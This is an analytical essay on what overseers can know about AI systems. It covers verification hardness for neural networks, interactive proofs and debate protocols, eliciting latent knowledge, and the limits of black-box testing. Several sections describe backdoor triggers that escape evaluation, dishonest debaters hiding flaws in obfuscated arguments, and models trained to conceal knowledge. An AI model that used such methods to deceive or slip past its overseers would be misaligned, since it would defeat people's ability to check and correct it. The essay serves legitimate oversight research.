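Even if a system cannot see its overseer, predicting what it will do may take too long to be practical. A long enough simulation can determine whether a deterministic program with finite memory and no new input halts. But a program with 300 bits of memory, about enough to store 37 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A computer that examined a billion billion states a second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to examine them all.

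Each extra bit doubles the number of states, a growth that engineers call state explosion. Examining the states one at a time becomes impractical, but an overseer can sometimes reason about many at once. For example, if no instruction in the program changes the first bit, the overseer can infer from the code that this bit keeps its initial value in every state the program reaches. To show that a fact takes too much computation to learn, we therefore have to rule out every fast method.

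### Forecasting a long computation

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Aaronson concedes that this standard is crude, since an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But he reports that polynomial time has usually matched what people can actually compute.

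Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Roughly, for any reasonable time limit, there is a class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer within the limit but that no algorithm can answer in much less time. For example, there is a class of questions that an algorithm can answer in about 2ⁿ steps but that no algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The proof does not depend on any conjecture.

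A similar argument limits forecasting:

1. Suppose a forecaster takes any program, any input and any number t, and always reports correctly, within t/2 steps, whether the program will output "yes" within t steps.
2. Write a program D that takes t as its input, runs the forecaster on D and t, and outputs the opposite of what the forecaster reports.
3. If t is large, D finishes within t steps, because the forecaster uses only half of them.
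4. If the forecaster reports that D will output "yes", D outputs "no". If it reports that D will not, D outputs "yes". The forecaster is wrong either way.

So no general method can forecast the result of every long computation much faster than running it. Lewis and Richardson argued, against Scriven, that a predictor and an avoider might not both have time to finish. Here the avoider, D, has time because we required the forecaster to be fast.

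Many individual programs still have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time takes about n steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the result directly.

### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems, including some with very simple rules, are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to follow them step by step. He drew many of his examples from cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

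Some of these automata are reducible. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the row starts with a single black cell, a short calculation with binary digits gives the colour of any later cell. Rule 30 is almost as simple, but by 2019 nobody had found a shortcut for its centre column. That year Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the column's nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n.

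Matthew Cook showed that Rule 110 can carry out any computation from a suitable starting pattern, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it can do so with only a polynomial slowdown. A method that could jump far ahead from every starting pattern would therefore predict other computations faster than the hierarchy theorem allows. Not every run of Rule 110 is irreducible, however, since cells that all start white stay white.

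Wolfram's idea is thus a theorem about general methods for some systems, but a conjecture about many of the particular systems he applies it to.

### Checking a neural network

An overseer may want to prove something about all of a trained network's outputs. Whether this is feasible depends partly on a problem that Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The machine could try all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but Aaronson points out that for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Nobody has proved that there is no efficient method.

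This became the question of whether P = NP. P is roughly the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, as nearly all complexity theorists assume, no NP-complete problem has an efficient general algorithm.

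In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that checking simple properties of neural networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs) is NP-complete. A ReLU outputs max(0, x) for input x. The problem is to determine whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range, such as a range of dangerous outputs.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three parts, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if any part is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true. Deciding whether the network ever reaches this total therefore also decides whether the formula can be true,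 which is a standard NP-complete problem.

The network must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, because setting every input to ½ would satisfy every clause. The test that Katz and colleagues give fails, since every value from 0 to 1 passes it. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 works, because only 0 and 1 meet this condition. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), found no reason to doubt the original claim.

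One input that triggers a dangerous output is enough to show that a network can produce one, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it cannot. Deciding whether a network never produces a dangerous output is therefore a problem in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, as many as the states of the 300-bit program. Yet their tool proved several properties, such as that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many of the ReLUs because their two cases made no difference to the property.

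If P and NP differ, NP-completeness implies that every efficient method fails on some networks, but it does not show that any given network is one of them. Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Großmann cites a stronger result, that checking simple properties of one class of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) is EXPSPACE-complete. An EXPSPACE-complete problem has no efficient general algorithm, whether or not P = NP, but some of its cases may still be easy.

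An annual competition measures how far verifiers get in practice. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. These are some of the tasks:

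| Network | Parameters | What a tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region of a 30-dimensional space gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all of the image's pixels |

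The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The largest network accounted for only 18 of these problems, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how verifiers perform on networks of that size. The trillion-weight model discussed earlier is about 7,000 times larger than that network. Most of the image problems also concern small changes to one image, which is far easier to specify than "never gives dangerous advice".

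Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. When tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that claimed a violation to produce an input that caused it, which they could check by running the network. A claim that a property always holds can't be checked this simply, and Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs of such claims.

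### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verification becomes intractable just as AI systems become powerful enough to make it essential. He models a system as a policy that maps inputs to outputs. A policy is perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output, and its alignment error is the share of inputs that lead to one. A type of system has expressiveness m if it can implement every yes-or-no function on any m inputs. Yao assumes that expressiveness rises with capability, and that society tolerates less error as the possible damage grows.

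His central proof resembles the one for ReLU networks. He turns any formula into a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all values of its variables, and checking this is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

The proof does not match the definition of expressiveness. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ combinations of values, but expressiveness m guarantees arbitrary behaviour on only m inputs. An overseer could test all m of them. We can repair the proof by assuming instead that the system can compute any short formula, as ReLU networks can.

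Yao also claims that the difficulty persists when some error is acceptable, including the rate of one in a billion that he thinks society will demand. But his proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, so it covers one in a billion only when m is at most 29. There are then at most about 540 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The proofs also don't show that verifying a more capable system always takes more computation. A more expressive type of system includes policies that are harder to check, but it also includes the policy that refuses every request, which is easy to check. Two benchmarks in the 2026 competition provide evidence that the computation needed depends on more than capability. One uses a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. The other compares image classifiers of two widths. The wider network was slightly more accurate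 in two settings, but the share of problems that the verifier could not settle in 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent in one setting and stayed at about 1.3 per cent in the other.

In another theorem, Yao considers a policy with a hidden cryptographic trigger. He claims that detecting the trigger takes exponential effort and that no method of making the policy safe can reliably remove it. However, the trigger in his construction responds to about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand. A trigger that responded to a single secret input would be much harder to find.

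Yao defends his focus on the worst case by arguing that powerful systems will seek out situations where their safeguards fail, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to worry about the worst input to a system. But coNP-completeness concerns the worst system a verifier might have to check, and developers have some choice over which system they build. The argument would be stronger if an AI system could influence its own design or its successor's, because it might then favour a design that is hard to verify.

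Großmann cites Yao's result among the worst-case limits on verifying alignment. The repaired theorem does support one such limit, that there is probably no efficient method for certifying every expressive system as perfectly safe.

### Does holding the weights amount to knowing what they imply?

Aaronson argues that an account of knowledge has to consider how much computation knowing something requires, and gives the example of "known" primes. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Nobody would say that we know a larger prime just because we can name "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1", even though this description fits exactly one number and a simple program would eventually find it.

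He suggests that the difference lies in the algorithms we have. Given k, we can produce the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. We know of no comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. Primes of this size are on average about 30 million apart, and testing even one candidate is slow.

The same distinction applies to an overseer that has the weights and software of a deterministic language model. Arguably, the overseer knows the model's answer to any prompt in much the way that we know the digits of 2ᵏ − 1, because it can find the answer by running the model. With a trillion weights, this takes a few trillion operations per token, which suitable hardware can do in a fraction of a second.

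One argument against counting these facts as known is that an overseer cannot act on a consequence it has not worked out. An example is "the first prompt in dictionary order to which the model gives instructions for making a nerve agent". If there is such a prompt, the weights and a precise definition of "instructions" determine it, just as arithmetic determines the next prime. But the overseer may have no feasible way to find it or to tell whether it exists. If holding the weights were enough for knowledge, a developer would know whether a model was safe as soon as training finished, and would have no reason to test it.

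The second answer is better for explicit knowledge, which an overseer needs when deciding whether to release a model. With the weights, the overseer can easily get individual answers from the model, but may still be unable to work out general facts about all its answers. The overseer can learn such a fact by noticing a helpful feature, such as a filter that blocks the output in question. It may also be able to check work that someone else has done. If someone finds a harmful prompt, the overseer can easily check it by running the model on it. For some claims that no such prompt exists, interactive proofs can let the overseer check the claim with much less computation than it would take to compute the answer.

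## What a weak overseer can learn from a stronger, untrusted system

An overseer may be able to check an answer that it could never compute. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, make this possible even for claims that have no known short evidence. The overseer questions a more powerful system, called the prover, and chooses its questions so that a prover defending a false claim will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

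### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if we can relabel the points of one so that its lines match those of the other. Giving the relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but it is harder to prove that they are not. Two graphs of 30 points have 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², ways to match up their points, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every pair of graphs.

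Suppose a prover claims that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic. The overseer can test the claim as follows:

1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose G₁ or G₂.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph the overseer chose.
4. If the answer is wrong, the overseer rejects the claim.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the relabelled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can work out which. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of guessing right is one in two each round, so its chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This probability is the test's soundness error, the chance that a checking procedure accepts a false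 claim.

The test works only if the coin tosses stay secret. A prover that could read the overseer's memory would pass every round, whatever the graphs were. The overseer also cannot convince anyone else by publishing its records, because it could have written down 20 choices and 20 matching answers without asking a prover, so a second overseer would have to run the test with its own coin tosses.

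### Every problem that fits in polynomial memory

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that these are exactly the problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time overseer, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes coNP, so the claim that a ReLU network never produces a dangerous output has an interactive proof, even though it may have no short written one.

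The sumcheck protocol shows how a weak overseer can check a claim made by a stronger, untrusted prover. For example, the prover might claim that a logical formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses is false for all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of values. The overseer can turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination that makes the formula true and 0 for the others. The prover's claim then becomes that the polynomial's values for all the combinations add up to 0.

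1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable only, and claims that it gives the sum over all values of the other variables.
2. The overseer checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The overseer replaces the first variable with a large random number, and the prover has to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the second variable, then the third, and so on.
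4. When every variable has a random number in its place, the overseer calculates the original polynomial's value itself and compares it with the prover's.

If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass step 2. The true and false polynomials have degree at most 1,000, so they agree at no more than 1,000 points. The overseer's random number will almost certainly not be one of them, in which case the prover's next claim is also false. This repeats each round until the overseer's own calculation exposes the false claim. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime above 2³⁰⁰, the soundness error (the chance that the overseer accepts a false total) is below 1 in 10⁸⁰.

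This takes only 300 rounds, but an honest prover may have to add up 2³⁰⁰ values to answer the questions, which no real system could do. So researchers also study doubly-efficient proofs, in which the prover needs only polynomial time and the overseer needs much less.

A further obstacle is that many questions about AI systems have no mathematical definition. Whether a contract is fair, for example, depends on human judgement, which we can consult but have no formula for. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box such as human judgement.

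### Debate

Adding a second untrusted system removes this obstacle. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

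Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 1,000 rounds one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract. The honest debater, however, must be able to count the primes in any of these ranges, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

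If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. A judge who questions a single prover can settle the same class of problems, but the debate theorem still holds when the judge consults a black box such as human judgement.

The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and the other, Bob, names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits: 30 to identify the gate, and three for its output and two inputs. The paper also proves that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, then for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm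 of the input's length.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing time, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

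Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to say which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he picks an interval at random and Alice keeps dividing it, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor, and Alice will win.

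The judge cannot solve this by believing any debater who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say that about a long and correct argument. If one step in a 10,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time and see only correct steps, just as they would if the whole argument were correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in the proof of the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor of x. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no easy way to tell these from honest ones. They conclude that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in a class called MA. These are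 roughly the claims with a written proof that the debater could check in full, using some random choices.

### Debates for honest systems with limited time

The doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023 works within this limit. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In one version, if the disputed computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. For a long contract, Bob would point to a faulty passage and a person would have to read only that passage.

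The debaters must be able to produce a complete argument that people could in principle check in full. Alice could not do this for x, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But the requirement also excludes honest debaters whose reasoning is short in their own terms but too long to write out in terms people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that AI systems may face this problem.

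*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, but does not have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and breaks it down further. If she is right about the direction of his error, she scores points in proportion to its size. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

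Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1, and Alice gains little. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will probably be off by only 0.01.

An honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim in her argument. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice. The theorem's bound on the extra computation contains the factor q × 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The judge has to answer only one question, at the end.

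Bob can also defeat some true claims by giving many subclaims a low probability. The theorem's guarantee that an honest Alice can win applies only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the majority verdict survives even if a tenth of all the studies are flawed. An argument that fails if any step is wrong is far less stable, and for such arguments the theorem does not guarantee that the protocol takes less work than writing out every step. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, so a rejection does not show that a claim is false.

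Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, return to a single prover, noting that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They assume instead that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the human judgements it uses are wrong. A dishonest prover must then falsify more than that share to obtain a false result. If the share is 1 per cent, a random check of 500 judgements will miss all the false ones less than 1 per cent of the time. The overseer must also check that the prover asked people the right questions, which the protocol does through further interactive proofs.

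Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement, the overseer has to check them all. A contract in which one misplaced comma costs millions is not robust in this sense, though an opposing debater could point to the comma.

### Experiments with debate

The theorems assume that the judge makes good use of the debate, and experiments test whether real judges do. Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews this work and describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate might therefore beat consultancy without making the judge any more accurate than they would be with no help.

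*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing judges' accuracy before and after a debate. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The judges were 507 people in five experiments and language models in more than 40 others. People's judgements improved, but the results for models were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent. Only the rise was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though the fall came close.

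*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why results differ. One stronger model proposed answers to code and logic tasks, another criticised them, and a weak model judged them. The tasks had answers that a program could check. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Debate had no effect in two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did much less checking once the critic joined in.

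Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. In theory, much of debate's power comes from many rounds, but there was no sign of that on these tasks.

Debate may not be the best format for a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, worked together to resolve their disagreements. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. Collaboration also removes a safeguard, because neither model has an incentive to expose an error that benefits both.

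### Information that nobody can check

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, but overseers most need help when the answer is unknown. Debate checks reasoning that someone can set out step by step, but a trained system may have learned many things from patterns in its data rather than through such reasoning.

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, calls information accessible if we can check it directly, or if a system trained on what we can check would provide it anyway, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, we can check a system's prediction of what a person will say, but not its report of what she is thinking, even if it predicts her words by modelling her thoughts. If we train the system to answer questions about her thoughts, it may learn to give the answers we find most convincing.

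Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* describes an overseer that would not have this problem. An overseer "epistemically dominates" a computation if, roughly, it knows everything the computation knows. Epistemic dominance is the closest formal counterpart to knowing every fact about a system.

The definition compares two sets of beliefs. We find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The computation may not answer questions, so we attribute beliefs to it by any reasonable method, such as inferring from a chess program's moves which side it expects to win. An observer then judges which set is better informed. Let X be any quantity with a limited range, A(X) the overseer's estimate of it, and Φ any suitably simple information about the two sets of beliefs. The overseer dominates the computation, from the observer's point of view, if:

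E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ], where E is what the observer expects.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 10 per cent, and the computation's estimate is 40 per cent. An observer who learns both figures should still put the chance at 10 per cent, because the overseer's estimate already reflects any useful information in the computation. The same must hold for every other question.

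No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since some computations will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore looks for a method that can take any computation and build a slightly more powerful overseer that dominates it. He calls such a method "ascription universal".

### Less than a full understanding

An overseer can dominate a system without understanding all of it, because the overseer needs to know only what the system knows. For example, one fact about a model is which prompt comes first in dictionary order among those that get it to give instructions for making a nerve agent. The model probably does not know this fact, so an overseer could dominate the model without knowing it either.

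An overseer dominates a system if it knows everything the system knows, and this may be enough to prevent deception. If a system designs a computer with a hidden flaw and plans to exploit it, the system knows about the flaw, so a dominating overseer would too. A flaw that neither knows about could still cause an accident. Dominance also requires knowing about more than the system itself, because most of what an AI system knows is about the rest of the world.

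The definition has several unresolved difficulties, most of which Christiano raises himself:

- He does not know how to define knowledge, so he compares beliefs instead. Dominance is therefore not factive. The observer may trust an overseer that is wrong, and a computation may beat the overseer by making a lucky guess.
- It is unclear which ways of attributing beliefs are reasonable. If a program simulates every atom in a room, does it have beliefs about the people inside?
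- The overseer must know every fact that the observer knows. If the observer has just thought of a random number, an overseer that does not know the number fails the test. Christiano hopes that a better definition will not depend on an observer.
- Some methods of prediction work well although nobody can explain why. The overseer would have to learn from their record when to trust them, and also work out what their internal quantities mean.

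Questions about the overseer cause another difficulty. A computation might know both that a model answers yes to some prompt and that the overseer does not know this. That is a Church–Fitch conjunction, so the overseer cannot know it. Christiano restricts Φ partly to avoid paradoxes of self-reference, but is not sure his condition is the right one. He also thinks none of the practical methods he lists, including versions of debate, is likely to be universal without further mechanisms.

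### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the narrower problem of getting a system to report what it already knows. Suppose a system predicts the readings of a pressure gauge on a tank, and its internal calculations show that the gauge is broken and the pressure is dangerously high. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses two kinds of system that training it to answer questions might produce. A "direct translator" would report the dangerous pressure. A "human simulator" would report what a person who saw only the gauge would conclude, which is that the tank is safe. If the trainers also rely on the gauge, they cannot tell the two apart when it works, and they may reward the human simulator when it is broken.

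Evidence suggests that language models contain knowledge their answers do not show. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), earlier researchers trained simple probes on models' internal activity and recovered correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. *MechELK* (2026) claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive.

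Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective ones involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which often revealed the secret and did not require access to the model's internal workings.

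In this experiment, Cywiński and colleagues knew the secret because they had planted it. An overseer with an ordinary model does not know what to look for or whether there is anything to find. Even a probe that is right on every question people can check might be tracking what people would believe instead of what is true. Tests on questions that people get wrong can help distinguish these possibilities, but someone has to know the right answers to score the tests.

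### Can an overseer know a claim that has a chance of being false?

Suppose G₁ and G₂ are different, and an overseer accepts this after 20 rounds of questions. The claim is true, so it meets the requirement that only truths can be known (factivity). But the same test could have led the overseer to accept a false claim.

On a strict view, the overseer does not know that the graphs are different, because its evidence does not rule out that they are isomorphic and the prover was very lucky. More rounds make such luck less likely but never impossible. Many people would similarly deny that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets knows that it will lose, and the chance of error there is about the same.

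On a more permissive view, the overseer does know. The ticket holder has the same evidence whether her ticket will win or lose, but if the graphs had been isomorphic, the overseer would almost certainly have seen the prover give a wrong answer. Other ways of learning mathematical facts can also go wrong, so if a one-in-a-million chance of error ruled out knowledge, people would know very little. An overseer that tried every relabelling itself would rely on hardware that can fail, and published proofs can contain mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint on prover–estimator debate was wrong until three of the authors corrected it.

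The permissive view seems closer to how people use the word "know", but a small soundness error is not always enough for knowledge. The soundness error is the chance that a false claim passes, which differs from the chance that a claim is false given that it passed. Suppose only one in a billion of a prover's claims is true. After 20 rounds, about 950 false claims pass for every true one. After 60 rounds, a claim that has passed has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being false.

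The overseer also needs good reason to believe that the soundness error is as small as it thinks. In the graph test, the error bound depends only on the overseer's own secret coin tosses and holds against every possible prover. Some protocols that Chen and colleagues describe are secure only against provers with limited computing power. A debate's verdict relies on one debater being honest and able to find the other's errors. If the overseer does not know that one of them is, it can learn at most that the claim is true if one of the debaters was honest and capable enough.

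## What tests can establish about an AI system's behaviour

An overseer without a capable helper can still test the system. In behavioural evaluation, the overseer judges a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs, and how much this establishes depends first on the number of tests.

Suppose a system fails on one in a million of the inputs users will send, and an evaluator tests it on n of those inputs, picked at random. The chance that all n tests miss the failure is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

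| Random tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 per cent |
| 1 million | 63 per cent |
| 3 million | 95 per cent |
| 4.6 million | 99 per cent |

If a system fails on average once in a million uses, an evaluator who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. If people then use the system a billion times, they will run into it about 1,000 times.

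If 3 million random tests reveal no failure, the evaluator can have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, because a higher rate would have produced a failure at least 95 per cent of the time. If only 100,000 tests have been run without a failure, the limit is 30 in a million. Tests cannot show that the rate is zero unless they cover every input.

### When the tests differ from use

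These figures assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies what happens when they do not. One of its examples is a self-driving car that its developers rarely tested in snow. The test results are poor evidence of how safe the car will be for an owner in a snowy region.

Srivastava considers a system that may behave unsafely on certain inputs, called triggers, and behaves exactly like a safe system on all others. Triggers make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs the system receives in use. L is the extra harm that the unsafe behaviour causes per trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

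If an evaluator draws m test inputs at random and mε is small, it will probably see no triggers. The safe and the unsafe system then give the same answers, although their average harm in use differs by at least δL. Whatever the evaluator estimates, it will be wrong by at least δL/2 about one of them. Allowing for the chance that a trigger does turn up, Srivastava proves that the expected error for at least one of the systems is no less than (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Suppose L is 1, and triggers make up one in a million test inputs but one in ten inputs in use. After 100,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 2.3 percentage points. (A slightly more careful version of the proof would double this figure.)

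An adaptive evaluator chooses each test based on the earlier answers. Srivastava handles this case by placing the triggers at random among all inputs. Each input is a trigger with probability ε, and the answers to other inputs don't help locate the triggers. Whatever tests the evaluator chooses, its probability of finding a trigger in m tests is at most mε, and its worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

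This second bound is much less worrying, because it contains ε where the first contains δ. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in the tests. If ε is one in a million, the error that the bound guarantees is less than one in four million, so the bound does not show that an adaptive evaluator would miss a large risk. The evaluator would do so only if the inputs in use contained triggers that it had no practical way to find. Srivastava argues that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, some systems could be unsafe in use even though no evaluator with limited computing time could tell them from safe ones by their outputs.

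The paper also calculates how many tests are needed to find a trigger by random sampling. If triggers make up a fraction ε of test inputs, the average is 1/ε, and ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough to find one with probability 1 − η. When ε is one in a thousand, the evaluator needs 1,000 tests on average, and 2,996 for a 95 per cent chance.

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models may not behave this way. Real failures also tend to cluster, so if a car skids on one snowy road, its testers know to try other snowy roads.

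Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity may be able to do better. Suppose they use a probe, a simple detector that reads this activity, to flag inputs the model is treating as triggers. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags, plus the share of other inputs it does not flag, minus 1. Srivastava claims that 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²) samples are enough to estimate the harm in use to within r with probability at least 1 − η. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, this formula implies that about 1.5 million samples would be enough to estimate the harm to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence.

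The proof of this claim is flawed because it corrects for the probe's mistakes with a formula that is not valid in general. If triggers and other inputs cause the same average harm, and the probe flags 70 per cent of triggers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other inputs, the formula overstates the harm from triggers by a third. The method also needs samples of real use. An evaluator that has these and can score the harm from each output could run the model on the samples and average the scores. By a standard bound, about 18,400 samples would give the same accuracy without a probe.

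### What passing a test certifies

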